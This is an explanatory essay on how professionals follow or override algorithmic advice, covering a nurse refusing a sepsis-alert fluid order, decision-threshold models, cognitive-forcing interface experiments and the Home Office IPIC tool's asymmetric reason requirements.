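# Designs that equalize responsibility for following and overriding algorithmic advice

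## Following, overriding and how to judge a remedy

Professionals in medicine, the courts, child welfare and hiring often decide cases with advice from an algorithm. They usually make the final decision and can take or reject the advice, but rejecting it can be more burdensome. They may have to explain why, may expect more blame if the case goes badly, and may have more typing to do. Designers, employers and lawmakers have devised various ways to even out this burden. The test of each remedy is whether people then reject more bad advice, and whether they also reject good advice as a result.

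Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from a few years ago at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose, according to Euronews (2025). Hart examined the woman and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working adequately, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

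Nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The hospital would not comment on the case, beyond a general statement that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it. The case bears on responsibility because Hart's refusal came across as "defiance", in Scientific American's word, even though he had a clinical reason and the patient in front of him. He could have cited an alert, a protocol and a direct order if he had given the fluids and the woman had died, but only his own judgment if he had refused and she had died of sepsis.

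The alert and the protocol combined a prediction with a recommendation. The flag was a prediction that the patient may well have sepsis. The call for fluids was a recommendation, meaning a proposed action or answer for a particular case. Here a hospital protocol attached the action to the flag, while in other systems the software proposes the action itself. Fluids could have been the wrong treatment for the woman even if she did have sepsis.

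A person follows a recommendation when their final decision matches it and overrides it when their decision differs. In 2025 Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues built a framework for judging AI-assisted decisions on the four possible outcomes. Following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice are successes, and appropriate reliance means doing both. Following incorrect advice is a compliance error, and overriding correct advice is a mistaken override. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure such behaviour, uses a slightly more demanding definition, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and also act on the difference. A nurse with less nerve than Hart might have met only the first requirement, seeing the catheter and understanding what it meant but hanging the fluids anyway.

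### Felt responsibility, blame and work

A responsibility asymmetry exists when overriding algorithmic advice brings more felt responsibility, blame or work than following it. These burdens have different sources, so a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. For example, a hospital may promise not to discipline nurses for overriding an alert but still require them to fill in a form afterwards.

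Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that the outcome is theirs. Someone who follows a recommendation can see the result as partly the system's doing, but someone who overrides it can't. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people overseeing an automated system, offers indirect support. Participants could choose from one, two, four or six actions, and they rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. They felt less responsible with one action than with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference between two, four and six, so what mattered was having any alternative at all. This makes it plausible that people who see only one real option feel less responsible for taking it. But the experiment did not compare people who followed advice with people who overrode it, so it doesn't show how much more responsible people feel for an override.

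Blame can come from patients, supervisors, auditors and courts. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give several examples of how overriding an algorithm can expose a professional to it. A doctor sued for malpractice has to show that the treatment did not deviate from accepted practice, which is harder if it departed from an algorithmic standard. A manager whose new hire performs badly can explain the choice more easily if every indicator was positive. The risk of blame also depends on the direction of the override. An insurer may question a doctor who orders an unnecessary test against the software's advice, but a doctor who skips a recommended test and misses a disease may face a lawsuit. A judge who jails a harmless defendant against a recommendation to release may never face criticism, since nobody observes how the defendant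 would have behaved if released. So the difference in blame between overriding and following should be largest where the algorithm recommends caution and the professional wants to take the risk.

Some clinicians expect blame for following algorithmic advice as well as for overriding it. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study, doctors were wary of the legal risk if their own assessment of a psychiatric patient differed from the software's. Three of the 20 British clinicians in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* raised the same worry about not following a recommendation. But a consultant psychiatrist in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* expected to be liable for following a harmful recommendation too, as "the clinician of record".

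*Community Health Nurses’ Knowledge and Perceptions of AI in Canada* comes closest to a direct comparison. Of 202 nurses, 157 (77.7%) were concerned about their responsibility if the AI offered a wrong recommendation, and 149 (73.8%) if they dismissed a correct one. These similar figures are a reason for caution about assuming a large asymmetry everywhere. They are not decisive, because the survey measured whether nurses worried but not how much, and a worry about wrong advice covers more than the act of following it. This evidence also concerns only what professionals fear. Researchers have used experimental jurors to study what other people would actually hold against them.

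Work is the burden that the procedure itself imposes. It can be an extra click, a supervisor's signature, or a written reason for rejecting the advice but not for accepting it, as in a British Home Office tool for immigration cases. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) recounts that child-welfare hotline workers, who needed a supervisor's approval to override their algorithm, were still less likely to follow it when the score on the screen misstated the risk. These findings are compatible because extra work stops some corrections but not others. Which ones it stops probably depends on how sure the person is.

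### The override threshold

A simple example makes that dependence exact. Let *q* be the chance, as the person sees it, that the recommendation is wrong. Assume there are only two possible decisions, so that rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer, and that following wrong advice and overriding right advice each carry a loss of 10. (All losses in this derivation are illustrative and in arbitrary units.) The expected loss is 10*q* from following and 10(1 − *q*) from overriding, so overriding has the lower expected loss when *q* exceeds 0.5.

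If a mistaken override carries an extra penalty of 5, such as a reprimand or self-reproach, the expected loss from overriding becomes 15(1 − *q*). Overriding then beats following only when 25*q* > 15, so the threshold rises to 0.6. A fixed loss of 2 for every override, right or wrong, produces the same threshold, because the condition becomes 10*q* > 10(1 − *q*) + 2, or 20*q* > 12. In both cases, a person who puts *q* between 0.5 and 0.6 follows advice they believe is probably wrong.

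An employer could also apply the penalty of 5 to compliance errors. Either mistake then costs 15 in total, and the threshold returns to 0.5. A larger penalty could overcorrect. If a compliance error costs 25 in total and a mistaken override 15, the threshold falls to 15/40, or 0.375, and the person rejects a recommendation that they think has a 60% chance of being right. In general, if *M* is the total cost of a mistaken override, *C* the total cost of a compliance error and *F* the fixed cost of any override, the threshold is (*M* + *F*)/(*M* + *C*).

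McLaughlin and Spiess derive thresholds of this kind for a choice between a safe and a risky action. In their model, the organisation and the decision-maker care equally about getting the case right, but only the decision-maker attaches an extra penalty to a mistake made against the advice. They prove that a larger extra penalty leads to more following and to decisions that are no better for the organisation and often worse. The penalty can be so large that people would decide better without a recommendation. Ordinary loss aversion can create this penalty without a supervisor or a court, if people compare how a case turned out with how it would have turned out had they followed the advice. On the illustrative numbers, someone who weighs such losses one and a half times as heavily as gains behaves exactly as though a mistaken override carried the penalty of 5. Some evidence suggests that recommendations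 affect preferences as well as beliefs, including a study of bail in Kentucky that found they changed how judges weigh risks.

A penalty on mistakes and a fixed cost both give a threshold of 0.6 here, but they differ at the extremes. The penalty applies only if the override turns out wrong, so a person who is certain that the advice is wrong can ignore the penalty, however large it is. A fixed cost applies to good overrides too. Raising it from 2 to 10 moves the threshold to 1, and above 10 the person follows advice they know to be wrong, a possibility that McLaughlin and Spiess also note. Imposing the same cost on following would cancel this effect, but it would mean more work for everyone.

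The model supports a target of 0.5 only if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and often they are not. Suppose a compliance error does harm of 30 and a mistaken override does harm of 10. A person who cared only about the harm would override whenever the probability that the advice was wrong exceeded 0.25. Adding a penalty of 5 to each mistake raises that threshold to 0.3. Equal penalties are therefore not quite neutral when the harms differ, whereas penalties proportional to the harm would leave the threshold at 0.25.

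The other limit is that evening out the burden changes only the decisions between the old threshold and the new one. Hart was sure, and he refused anyway. A fairer rule would free a nurse to object if they put the chance of error at 55%. A nurse who never noticed the catheter and put the chance at 5% would have followed the order under either rule. If most compliance errors in a workplace come from people who never suspected a problem, changing the penalties will do little unless it also gets them to check more carefully.

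### Counting both kinds of mistake

Because a lower threshold for overriding advice allows more good and bad overrides, a remedy should be judged by both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. Suppose a new design cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 60% to 30% but raises rejection of right advice from 5% to 15%. Whether the design helps depends on how often the tool is right. A test containing only wrong advice would show only the improvement.

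With a tool that is 80% accurate, 100 cases contain 20 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones. Before the change, people follow 12 of the wrong recommendations and override 4 of the right ones, for a total of 16 errors. Afterwards, they follow 6 wrong ones and override 12 right ones, for a total of 18. The design halves the compliance errors it was meant to prevent but makes decisions worse overall. With a tool that is only 60% accurate, the same design cuts total errors from 27 to 21.

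| Accuracy of the tool (illustration) | Errors per 100 cases before | Errors per 100 cases after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 compliance + 3 override = 27 | 12 + 9 = 21 |
| 75% | 15 + 3.75 = 18.75 | 7.5 + 11.25 = 18.75 |
| 80% | 12 + 4 = 16 | 6 + 12 = 18 |

If the tool's accuracy is *a*, the design prevents a compliance error in 30% of the cases where the advice is wrong, or 0.30(1 − *a*) errors per case overall. It adds a mistaken override in 10% of the cases where the advice is right, or 0.10*a* errors per case. The design therefore breaks even when *a* = 0.30/0.40, or 75%. It reduces total errors when accuracy is lower than that and increases them when accuracy is higher.

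A design can therefore go from useful to harmful even if staff behave exactly as before. A clinic that adopts it alongside a 70% accurate tool, and later upgrades to an 85% accurate one, has passed the break-even point. Staff might follow the better tool more often, in which case the clinic would have to measure both rates again. The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a compliance error does three times the harm of a mistaken override, the equation becomes 0.90(1 − *a*) = 0.10*a*, and the design reduces total harm as long as the tool is less than 90% accurate. A hospital worried about one catastrophic kind of compliance error could reasonably accept more mistakes overall.

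Total accuracy is not an adequate measure on its own either. Schoeffer and colleagues give a hypothetical example with a 70% accurate tool and people who start out following half of its recommendations at random, which makes them right 50% of the time. One intervention lowers following to 30% and raises accuracy to 60%, because every recommendation that people still follow is correct. Another raises following to 90% and also gives 60% accuracy, although every remaining override is a mistake. The two interventions look equal if a study reports only the ten-point gain, but they differ greatly if human oversight is meant to catch errors, because people catch all of the tool's errors under the first and none under the second.

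### Shifting the threshold or telling good advice from bad

Those interventions differ in whether people got better at telling right advice from wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the ability to distinguish two kinds of case from a general leaning toward one answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people taking algorithmic advice. The hit rate is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Discrimination, written *d′*, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. The response bias *c* is minus half the sum of the same two *z* values. It is negative when a person leans toward accepting advice whatever its quality, and positive when they lean toward rejecting it.

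In the illustrative design above, the hit rate fell from 95% to 85% and the false alarm rate fell from 60% to 30%. Discrimination rose slightly, from 1.39 to 1.56, while bias moved much more, from −0.95 to −0.26, so the design mostly made people harder to persuade. Without any improvement in discrimination, cutting acceptance of wrong advice to 30% would have raised rejection of right advice to about 19% instead of 15%. That difference is useful, but it is a small part of the effect. If people had learned to accept only 30% of bad recommendations while still rejecting only 5% of good ones, errors with the 80% accurate tool would have fallen from 16 to 10. There would also be no break-even point, because the design would help at any accuracy below 100%.

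In the simple model, penalties change the person's bias but give them no new information about the case. Penalties might improve discrimination indirectly, since someone who can safely override has more reason to check, but this is a conjecture to test in each design. A shift in bias is not always bad. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral bias works best when the person and the algorithm are about equally accurate. Leaning toward acceptance works better when the algorithm is more accurate, and leaning toward scepticism works better when the person is.

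An interface can raise accuracy by making people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings, with AI advice that was right for 75% of them. The plainest interface showed only the AI's overall verdict. The richest added separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications, with an explanation for each. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest interface and 66.9% with the richest. With the richest interface, people followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Both groups scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every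 verdict.

Mishra and colleagues plot each interface by how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice. A uniform rise in following moves a point along a line with a slope of −1, and the observed slope between the plainest and richest interfaces was −0.88. Keeping accuracy constant would require a slope of −3, because a 75% accurate tool gives right advice three times as often as wrong advice. The illustrative design moves along that −3 slope in the other direction. People accept 30 points fewer of the wrong recommendations and reject 10 points more of the right ones, which leaves accuracy unchanged when the tool is 75% accurate. The same test applies to the experiment, which moved people toward following, and to a remedy for the responsibility asymmetry, which would move them toward overriding.

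If people cannot tell good advice from bad, any push toward overriding makes them less accurate, as long as the tool is right more than half the time. Schoeffer and colleagues consider a person who follows 70% of the recommendations of a 70% accurate tool but cannot tell which ones are correct. That person is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who follows every recommendation. Making this person less afraid to override would lower their accuracy further.

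### How common over-reliance is

Whether a workplace needs to encourage overriding depends on which way its people already err, and the recent evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contrary information, in AI-assisted decisions that include medical diagnosis. They add that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. In the used-car experiment, mistaken overrides made up 20.8% of all decisions and compliance errors about 15%. People followed about 61% of the wrong recommendations and overrode about 28% of the right ones, but right recommendations were three times as common.

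Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets, from dermatology to deepfake detection, points further toward under-reliance. When people's first judgment differed from the algorithm's, they adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. The algorithm correctly disagreed with people in about 21% of cases and incorrectly disagreed in about 13%. People therefore rejected good advice in roughly 14 of every 100 cases and gave in to bad advice in fewer than 3. In about 10 more, by subtraction, the person and the algorithm had initially made the same mistake. Those count as compliance errors by the definition above, but relieving people of blame would not have prevented them, because people had no doubt to act on.

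*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found both errors at much lower rates. Teams missed 3.9% of the chances for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. This rate of over-reliance rose above 10% when a team's two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

None of these studies made people's jobs or licences depend on the advice they took, so they may understate the pressure to follow advice in a hospital with a protocol and a charge nurse. Still, they make it risky to assume that professionals everywhere defer too much. McLaughlin and Spiess allow that an extra burden on overriding can improve decisions if the decision-maker already weighs the two mistakes differently from the organisation. A department whose staff already reject a good deal of sound advice might do better to keep some of that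 burden, even if staff find it unfair.

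## Interfaces that require an active choice

The layout of a screen can make following a recommendation much less work than overriding it. If an ordering screen opens with the suggested dose filled in, a doctor can follow the advice by pressing Enter, but to override it has to delete the number, work out another and type it in. In an active-choice design, no recommendation takes effect until the user deliberately selects or endorses it. This might make following the advice about as much work as overriding it, and people who had selected an answer themselves might feel more responsible for it.

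The idea comes from behavioural research on defaults, the outcomes people get if they do nothing. An American employer with a 401(k), a workplace retirement savings plan, can leave new staff out until they opt in or enrol them until they opt out. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a third option, which has no default and requires new hires to choose. They found that it raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points compared with opting in. Within three months of hiring, it also produced a pattern of saving that would have taken thirty months under opt-in enrolment. Many employees had apparently been putting off the decision rather than refusing to save.

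In their model, a compulsory choice works best when people procrastinate a lot and want very different savings rates, while poor financial knowledge favours automatic enrolment. Similarly, requiring a choice about algorithmic advice probably makes most sense when the right answer varies from case to case in ways that the professional can detect and the algorithm can't, and least sense when the professional's judgement is less informed than the algorithm's advice. The comparison is limited, though, because employees are the authority on how much they want to save. Getting them to decide therefore solved most of the problem, whereas a doctor can decide deliberately on a dose and still get it wrong.

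### What the user has to do

Suppose hospital software suggests fluids for a patient with suspected sepsis. The simplest active-choice design shows the suggestion next to an empty order field, so the nurse or doctor has to select a treatment whether or not it matches the advice. This removes the extra typing needed to override a prefilled field, but it doesn't change who gets the blame if the patient dies.

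With explicit endorsement, the user reads the suggestion and presses a button such as "I agree with this treatment" before the order goes through. This adds one click to following the advice, which does little to balance the work if overriding still requires a form. The larger aim is to change how responsible the user feels. A stored record of the click may also affect blame, since it ties a named person to the approval.

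Software can also hide its advice until the user asks for it. The user looks at the patient's data and decides whether to press a button that reveals the suggestion. Consulting the algorithm then takes more work, and a user who never presses the button has no advice to follow or override. They might expect less blame for a decision that differs from advice they never saw, although a supervisor could ask why they didn't look.

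A delay makes users wait, either before the advice appears or between seeing it and being able to decide. The wait is equally long whether they follow or override the advice, so it doesn't change the difference in work between the two. A delay can help only if people use the time to think.

Finally, the software can require a check before it accepts the order, such as confirming that the patient has no sign of kidney failure. This makes following the advice more work if only acceptance triggers the check. Unlike a delay, it also directs attention to something specific. In the Nevada case, a nurse who had missed the dialysis catheter might have found it through such a check.

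Delays and checks are forms of cognitive forcing, interface steps that interrupt quick acceptance and prompt analysis. The threshold formula from the previous section shows how they differ from a click. If following carries a fixed burden *G*, a person overrides when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds (*M* + *F* − *G*)/(*M* + *C*). As before, *M* and *C* are the losses from a mistaken override and a compliance error, and *F* is the fixed burden of overriding. With *M* and *C* at 10, *F* at 2 and *G* at zero, the threshold is 0.6. A check that applies only to following lowers the threshold to 0.5 if it raises *G* to 2, and to 0.4 if it raises *G* to 4, which is an overcorrection if the two mistakes are equally harmful. A delay adds the same amount to *F* and *G*, so it doesn't change the threshold.

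Clicking to endorse advice takes almost no effort, so it can affect the threshold only by changing *C*. If clicking "I agree" made people feel worse about compliance errors and raised *C* from 10 to 14, the threshold would fall to 12/24, or 0.5. Most experiments in this area have studied effort and delay rather than whether a click has this psychological effect.

### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

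Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is competent. Explanations might then make the AI seem more competent without leading people to check its advice. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt this kind of quick thinking, so the researchers tried similar interruptions with AI advice.

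Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it erred, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. The analysis covered 199 people recruited online, each of whom tried two versions of the interface.

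Two versions showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three used cognitive forcing, which required people to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it if they wanted to. Some participants had no AI help.

When the AI gave wrong advice about which ingredient to remove, the forcing designs reduced acceptance of it from 64% to 48%. The share of people who found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI help got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment is no reason to prefer deciding first over waiting.

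Buçinca and colleagues do not separately report how often people rejected right advice, but their other figures allow an estimate. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with immediate explanations and 57% with forcing. Out of every 100 questions, 25 came with wrong advice, and forcing raised the number of those that people got right from 2 to about 7. Among the 75 with right advice, the number people got right must have fallen from about 54 to about 50, so they rejected right advice roughly 33% of the time with forcing, up from 28%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing less reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions.

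The loss on good advice almost cancelled the gain on bad advice, because good advice was three times as common. Still, people became better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. Their *d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5, which is still poor. These estimates are rough because they are calculated from rounded group averages.

Participants liked the forcing designs less, but by a smaller margin than the paper's summary suggests. They rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often were slightly lower, but neither difference was significant. There was a clearer correlation between disliking a system and using it well, with participants resisting wrong advice best on the systems they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by staff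 preference could easily end up with the version that let the most errors through.

The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that measures how much someone enjoys mental effort. Forcing cut acceptance of wrong advice from 77% to 57% among people high in the trait. Among people low in it, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant drop. The researchers conclude that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups, but the evidence for this is mixed. The share who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice rose significantly in both groups, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. When participants also had to choose the best replacement, only the high group improved significantly. The high group gained the most, but it was also the only group that trusted and preferred the forcing designs less.

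### Prompts and comparisons that help people check

A forced wait leaves users to decide what to think about. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested more specific prompts in AI-assisted writing, where people increasingly review a long draft and the plan behind it instead of a single answer. They gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. The AI produced a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step.

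Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. One group then had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

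The assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and the what-if group most often, a significant difference. Neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed". The control group rejected sound work most often and the assumptions group least often, but none of those differences was significant. So there is no sign that the assumptions prompt made people reject sound work, although only two of the tasks were free of errors and one of those was a very short warm-up. The finding that the prompt reduced over-reliance comes from a comparison with another prompt that may have been unhelpful.

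A further analysis, meant to adjust for differences between tasks and participants, conflicts with the raw figures. In it, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group. The order of all four groups is reversed, and tasks with errors appear easier rather than harder. This would happen if the model had accurate and inaccurate answers swapped, but Ghosh and colleagues interpret the results as they stand. The prompt may have helped a good deal or done harm, depending on which analysis is right.

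Another approach is to make the check easier. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tests a design that shows doctors an AI diagnosis of a chest X-ray together with four other X-rays in which physicians had confirmed the same condition, so that they can compare the images and see whether the diagnosis fits. Sixty-nine physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from 14 options. Depending on the question, they had the comparison images, a map of the regions that influenced the AI, the AI's diagnosis alone, or no AI help. The AI was right in two-thirds of cases.

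When the AI was right, doctors were correct 69% of the time with the comparison images and 64% with the diagnosis alone, so they rejected 31% of right diagnoses instead of 36%. This five-point gain is well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 27% with or without the images. The study does not give the rate at which they accepted wrong diagnoses, and it can't be calculated from their accuracy because a doctor who missed the correct answer may have chosen a different wrong one.

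The software did not require doctors to look closely at the images or say whether they agreed with the AI. Solomon and colleagues therefore tested whether useful evidence helps people check the AI's advice, not the effect of requiring them to check it. The distinction matters because the effort of checking seems to affect how much people rely on the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in five earlier experiments with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

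The X-ray results also suggest that any form of forcing can restore a judgment that a person would have made alone but can't supply missing expertise. Doctors without AI help were right on only 24% of the cases that the AI got wrong, so wrong advice had not taken away any accuracy that more thought could recover. In the meal experiment, wrong advice had reduced accuracy from 49% to 8%, so there was a lot to regain.

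This may be one reason forcing has failed in some clinical settings. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people low in need for cognition. It does not report separate rates for right and wrong advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, physicians who had to make an independent assessment were no better at detecting malfunctions and took longer over their diagnoses. This finding does not show how often they rejected sound output.

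Doctors' opinions are a poor guide to whether such exercises work. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomised trial in which doctors who used an exercise designed to counter bias believed it was effective, but it did not make their diagnoses more accurate. The trial did not involve AI, so there was no advice to accept or reject.

### Adapting the interruption to the user's trust

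If forcing makes some people reject good advice, software could interrupt only those who seem too ready to accept it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's answer and stated confidence and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

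Doctors' trust in the AI predicted how they responded to its next recommendation. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. These rates cover only cases in which the doctor's initial diagnosis differed from the AI's.

The researchers therefore had the software add an explanation supporting the AI's answer when a user's trust was 4 or lower out of 10, and give reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In a test with a real language model and 60 lay participants, low-trust users rejected 44.4% of correct advice with this treatment and 65.1% without it. High-trust users accepted 42.4% of wrong advice with it and 56.4% without it. Always showing either type of explanation worked less well.

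Some of that benefit may have come from delay. In the main experiments on supporting explanations, users who received an explanation had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before they could answer, while the comparison group did not have to wait. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested delay alone, using the science questions. When high-trust users had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, they accepted less wrong advice and their final answers were more accurate. The sum of the two error rates also fell, so any increase in rejecting right advice was smaller than the decrease in accepting wrong advice.

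A 10-second message that "The AI is thinking...", shown to low-trust users before the advice, did not make them more willing to accept good recommendations. The likely explanation is that waiting makes people less hasty but gives a sceptic no new reason to believe the AI. The result doesn't show that a delay has to come after the advice, because the two pauses also differed in their wording and in who saw them, and the 30-second wait in the meal experiment came before the advice.

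Few workplaces could copy this system directly. Participants found out at once whether the AI had been right, whereas a clinician may find out weeks later or never. Participants also reported their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of each session instead, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with reported trust. Adaptation also makes blame harder to assign, because two nurses with the same patient could see opposite arguments about the same recommendation. Anyone reviewing the case would need to know which argument each nurse had seen.

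### Whether an endorsement click does anything

None of these experiments compared people who had to endorse a recommendation with people who did not, so they don't show what effect endorsing has. In the meal, X-ray and trust studies, every participant selected an answer, and in the writing study even the control group had to click. The results show only how extra effort, delay or information affects people who already have to act.

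An active choice does not seem to be enough by itself. People in the meal experiment accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions even though they had to find the ingredient in a menu and select it. A prefilled answer might have led to even more errors, but many remained without one. In a separate interview study, Ghosh and colleagues had 12 other people try writing tasks with the assumptions prompt, the what-if prompt and the plain "Proceed" button. None said the plain version supported critical thinking, and one said it had "nothing there".

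There is even less evidence on felt responsibility. In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) point out that studies of designs that deliberately require effort rarely measure whether people still experience the decision as their own, and measure trust or satisfaction instead. They have developed a 22-item questionnaire to measure this. One item covers whether people feel less responsible for the consequences because they followed the system's advice, which is very close to the responsibility asymmetry. They were still collecting data for their own study when they described it. It compares a single recommendation with two competing diagnoses, so it will not test an endorsement click either.

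In the experiment on overseers in the previous section, people felt less responsible if they had only one available action. A screen whose only button is "OK" resembles that condition, while one with equally prominent buttons for agreeing and disagreeing offers a real alternative. It is reasonable to expect the second screen to make people feel more responsible for following the advice, but this is an untested guess.

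Any such effect could also wear off. A nurse who endorses dozens of correct suggestions in a shift may start pressing the button without reading them. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites work suggesting that cognitive forcing can worsen automation bias and cause "alert fatigue" among physicians, meaning that they stop paying attention to frequent warnings. This makes it plausible that people would also become habituated to endorsement clicks. That habit might form even faster, because a warning signals a possible problem, while people clicking an endorsement button are usually approving something that looks fine.

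The experiments were too short to find out. The meal and X-ray studies each took about 15 minutes, and the writing study took about an hour. Participants in the writing study examined the assumptions behind more steps than the software required, so they were not just clicking through. But they had only five tasks and knew that good feedback could earn a bonus. A useful test would randomly assign hospital wards to have an endorsement button or not, then compare error rates and felt responsibility in the first week and after several months.

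If habituation proves serious, interrupting people less often may work better. Buçinca and colleagues propose using the strongest forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the final decision. This would save time and might keep the interruptions noticeable, but the software would have to predict when the person and the AI were about to reach a wrong decision together.

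## Requiring reasons for following as well as overriding

An endorsement click records agreement with a recommendation but not the reason for it. Some organisations require reasons only from people who disagree, which makes overriding more work than following. Symmetric justification would correct this by requiring the same kind of reason for both. Such a rule is easy to impose, but it doesn't guarantee equal effort or more careful checking.

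### A rule that burdens only rejection

The British Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to suggest what its caseworkers should do next. The tool applies fixed rules to immigration records, without machine learning, and recommends people for particular actions. Officials can accept a recommendation, reject it or put it on hold.

Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, described the procedure in a legal complaint that draws on the Home Office's training materials. Accepting a recommendation is the only choice that doesn't require a reason. An official who rejects one must choose a reason from a drop-down menu, which includes "reason not listed", and can add an explanation in an optional box. Putting a case on hold also requires a reason.

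The time limits differ too. Under several of the tool's sets of rules, officials have 5 days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. (For people who failed to get settled status under the EU scheme, decisions instead take effect when the next weekly batch arrives.) Privacy International sees the longer window as another feature encouraging acceptance. But it could also encourage rejection, because a rejection that can be changed for 20 days is less final and may be easier to make. It also gives officials four times as long to undo a mistaken rejection as a mistaken acceptance, even though the mistaken acceptance may be the one that leads to enforcement action against somebody.

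The training materials give the reasons a sensible purpose, "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". Rejections are more useful for this than acceptances because they point to possible faults. But when an official selects "reason not listed" and leaves the box empty, the people who maintain the rules learn almost nothing, and the official still has to complete an extra step. The reasons also cover only the faults that officials noticed, because the menu doesn't appear when a caseworker accepts a recommendation, even one based on an out-of-date record.

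The Home Office described the tool differently to the Information Commissioner, Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It added that accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. This narrows the gap in work between accepting and rejecting. But officials who reject a recommendation also have to update other systems, so that the tool does not recommend the same person again, and giving a reason is still an extra step.

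The absence of targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations answers only part of the criticism. An earlier article, Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, warns that officials with heavy workloads and backlogs may approve recommendations because approval is quicker. They have reason to do so even if nobody counts their approvals.

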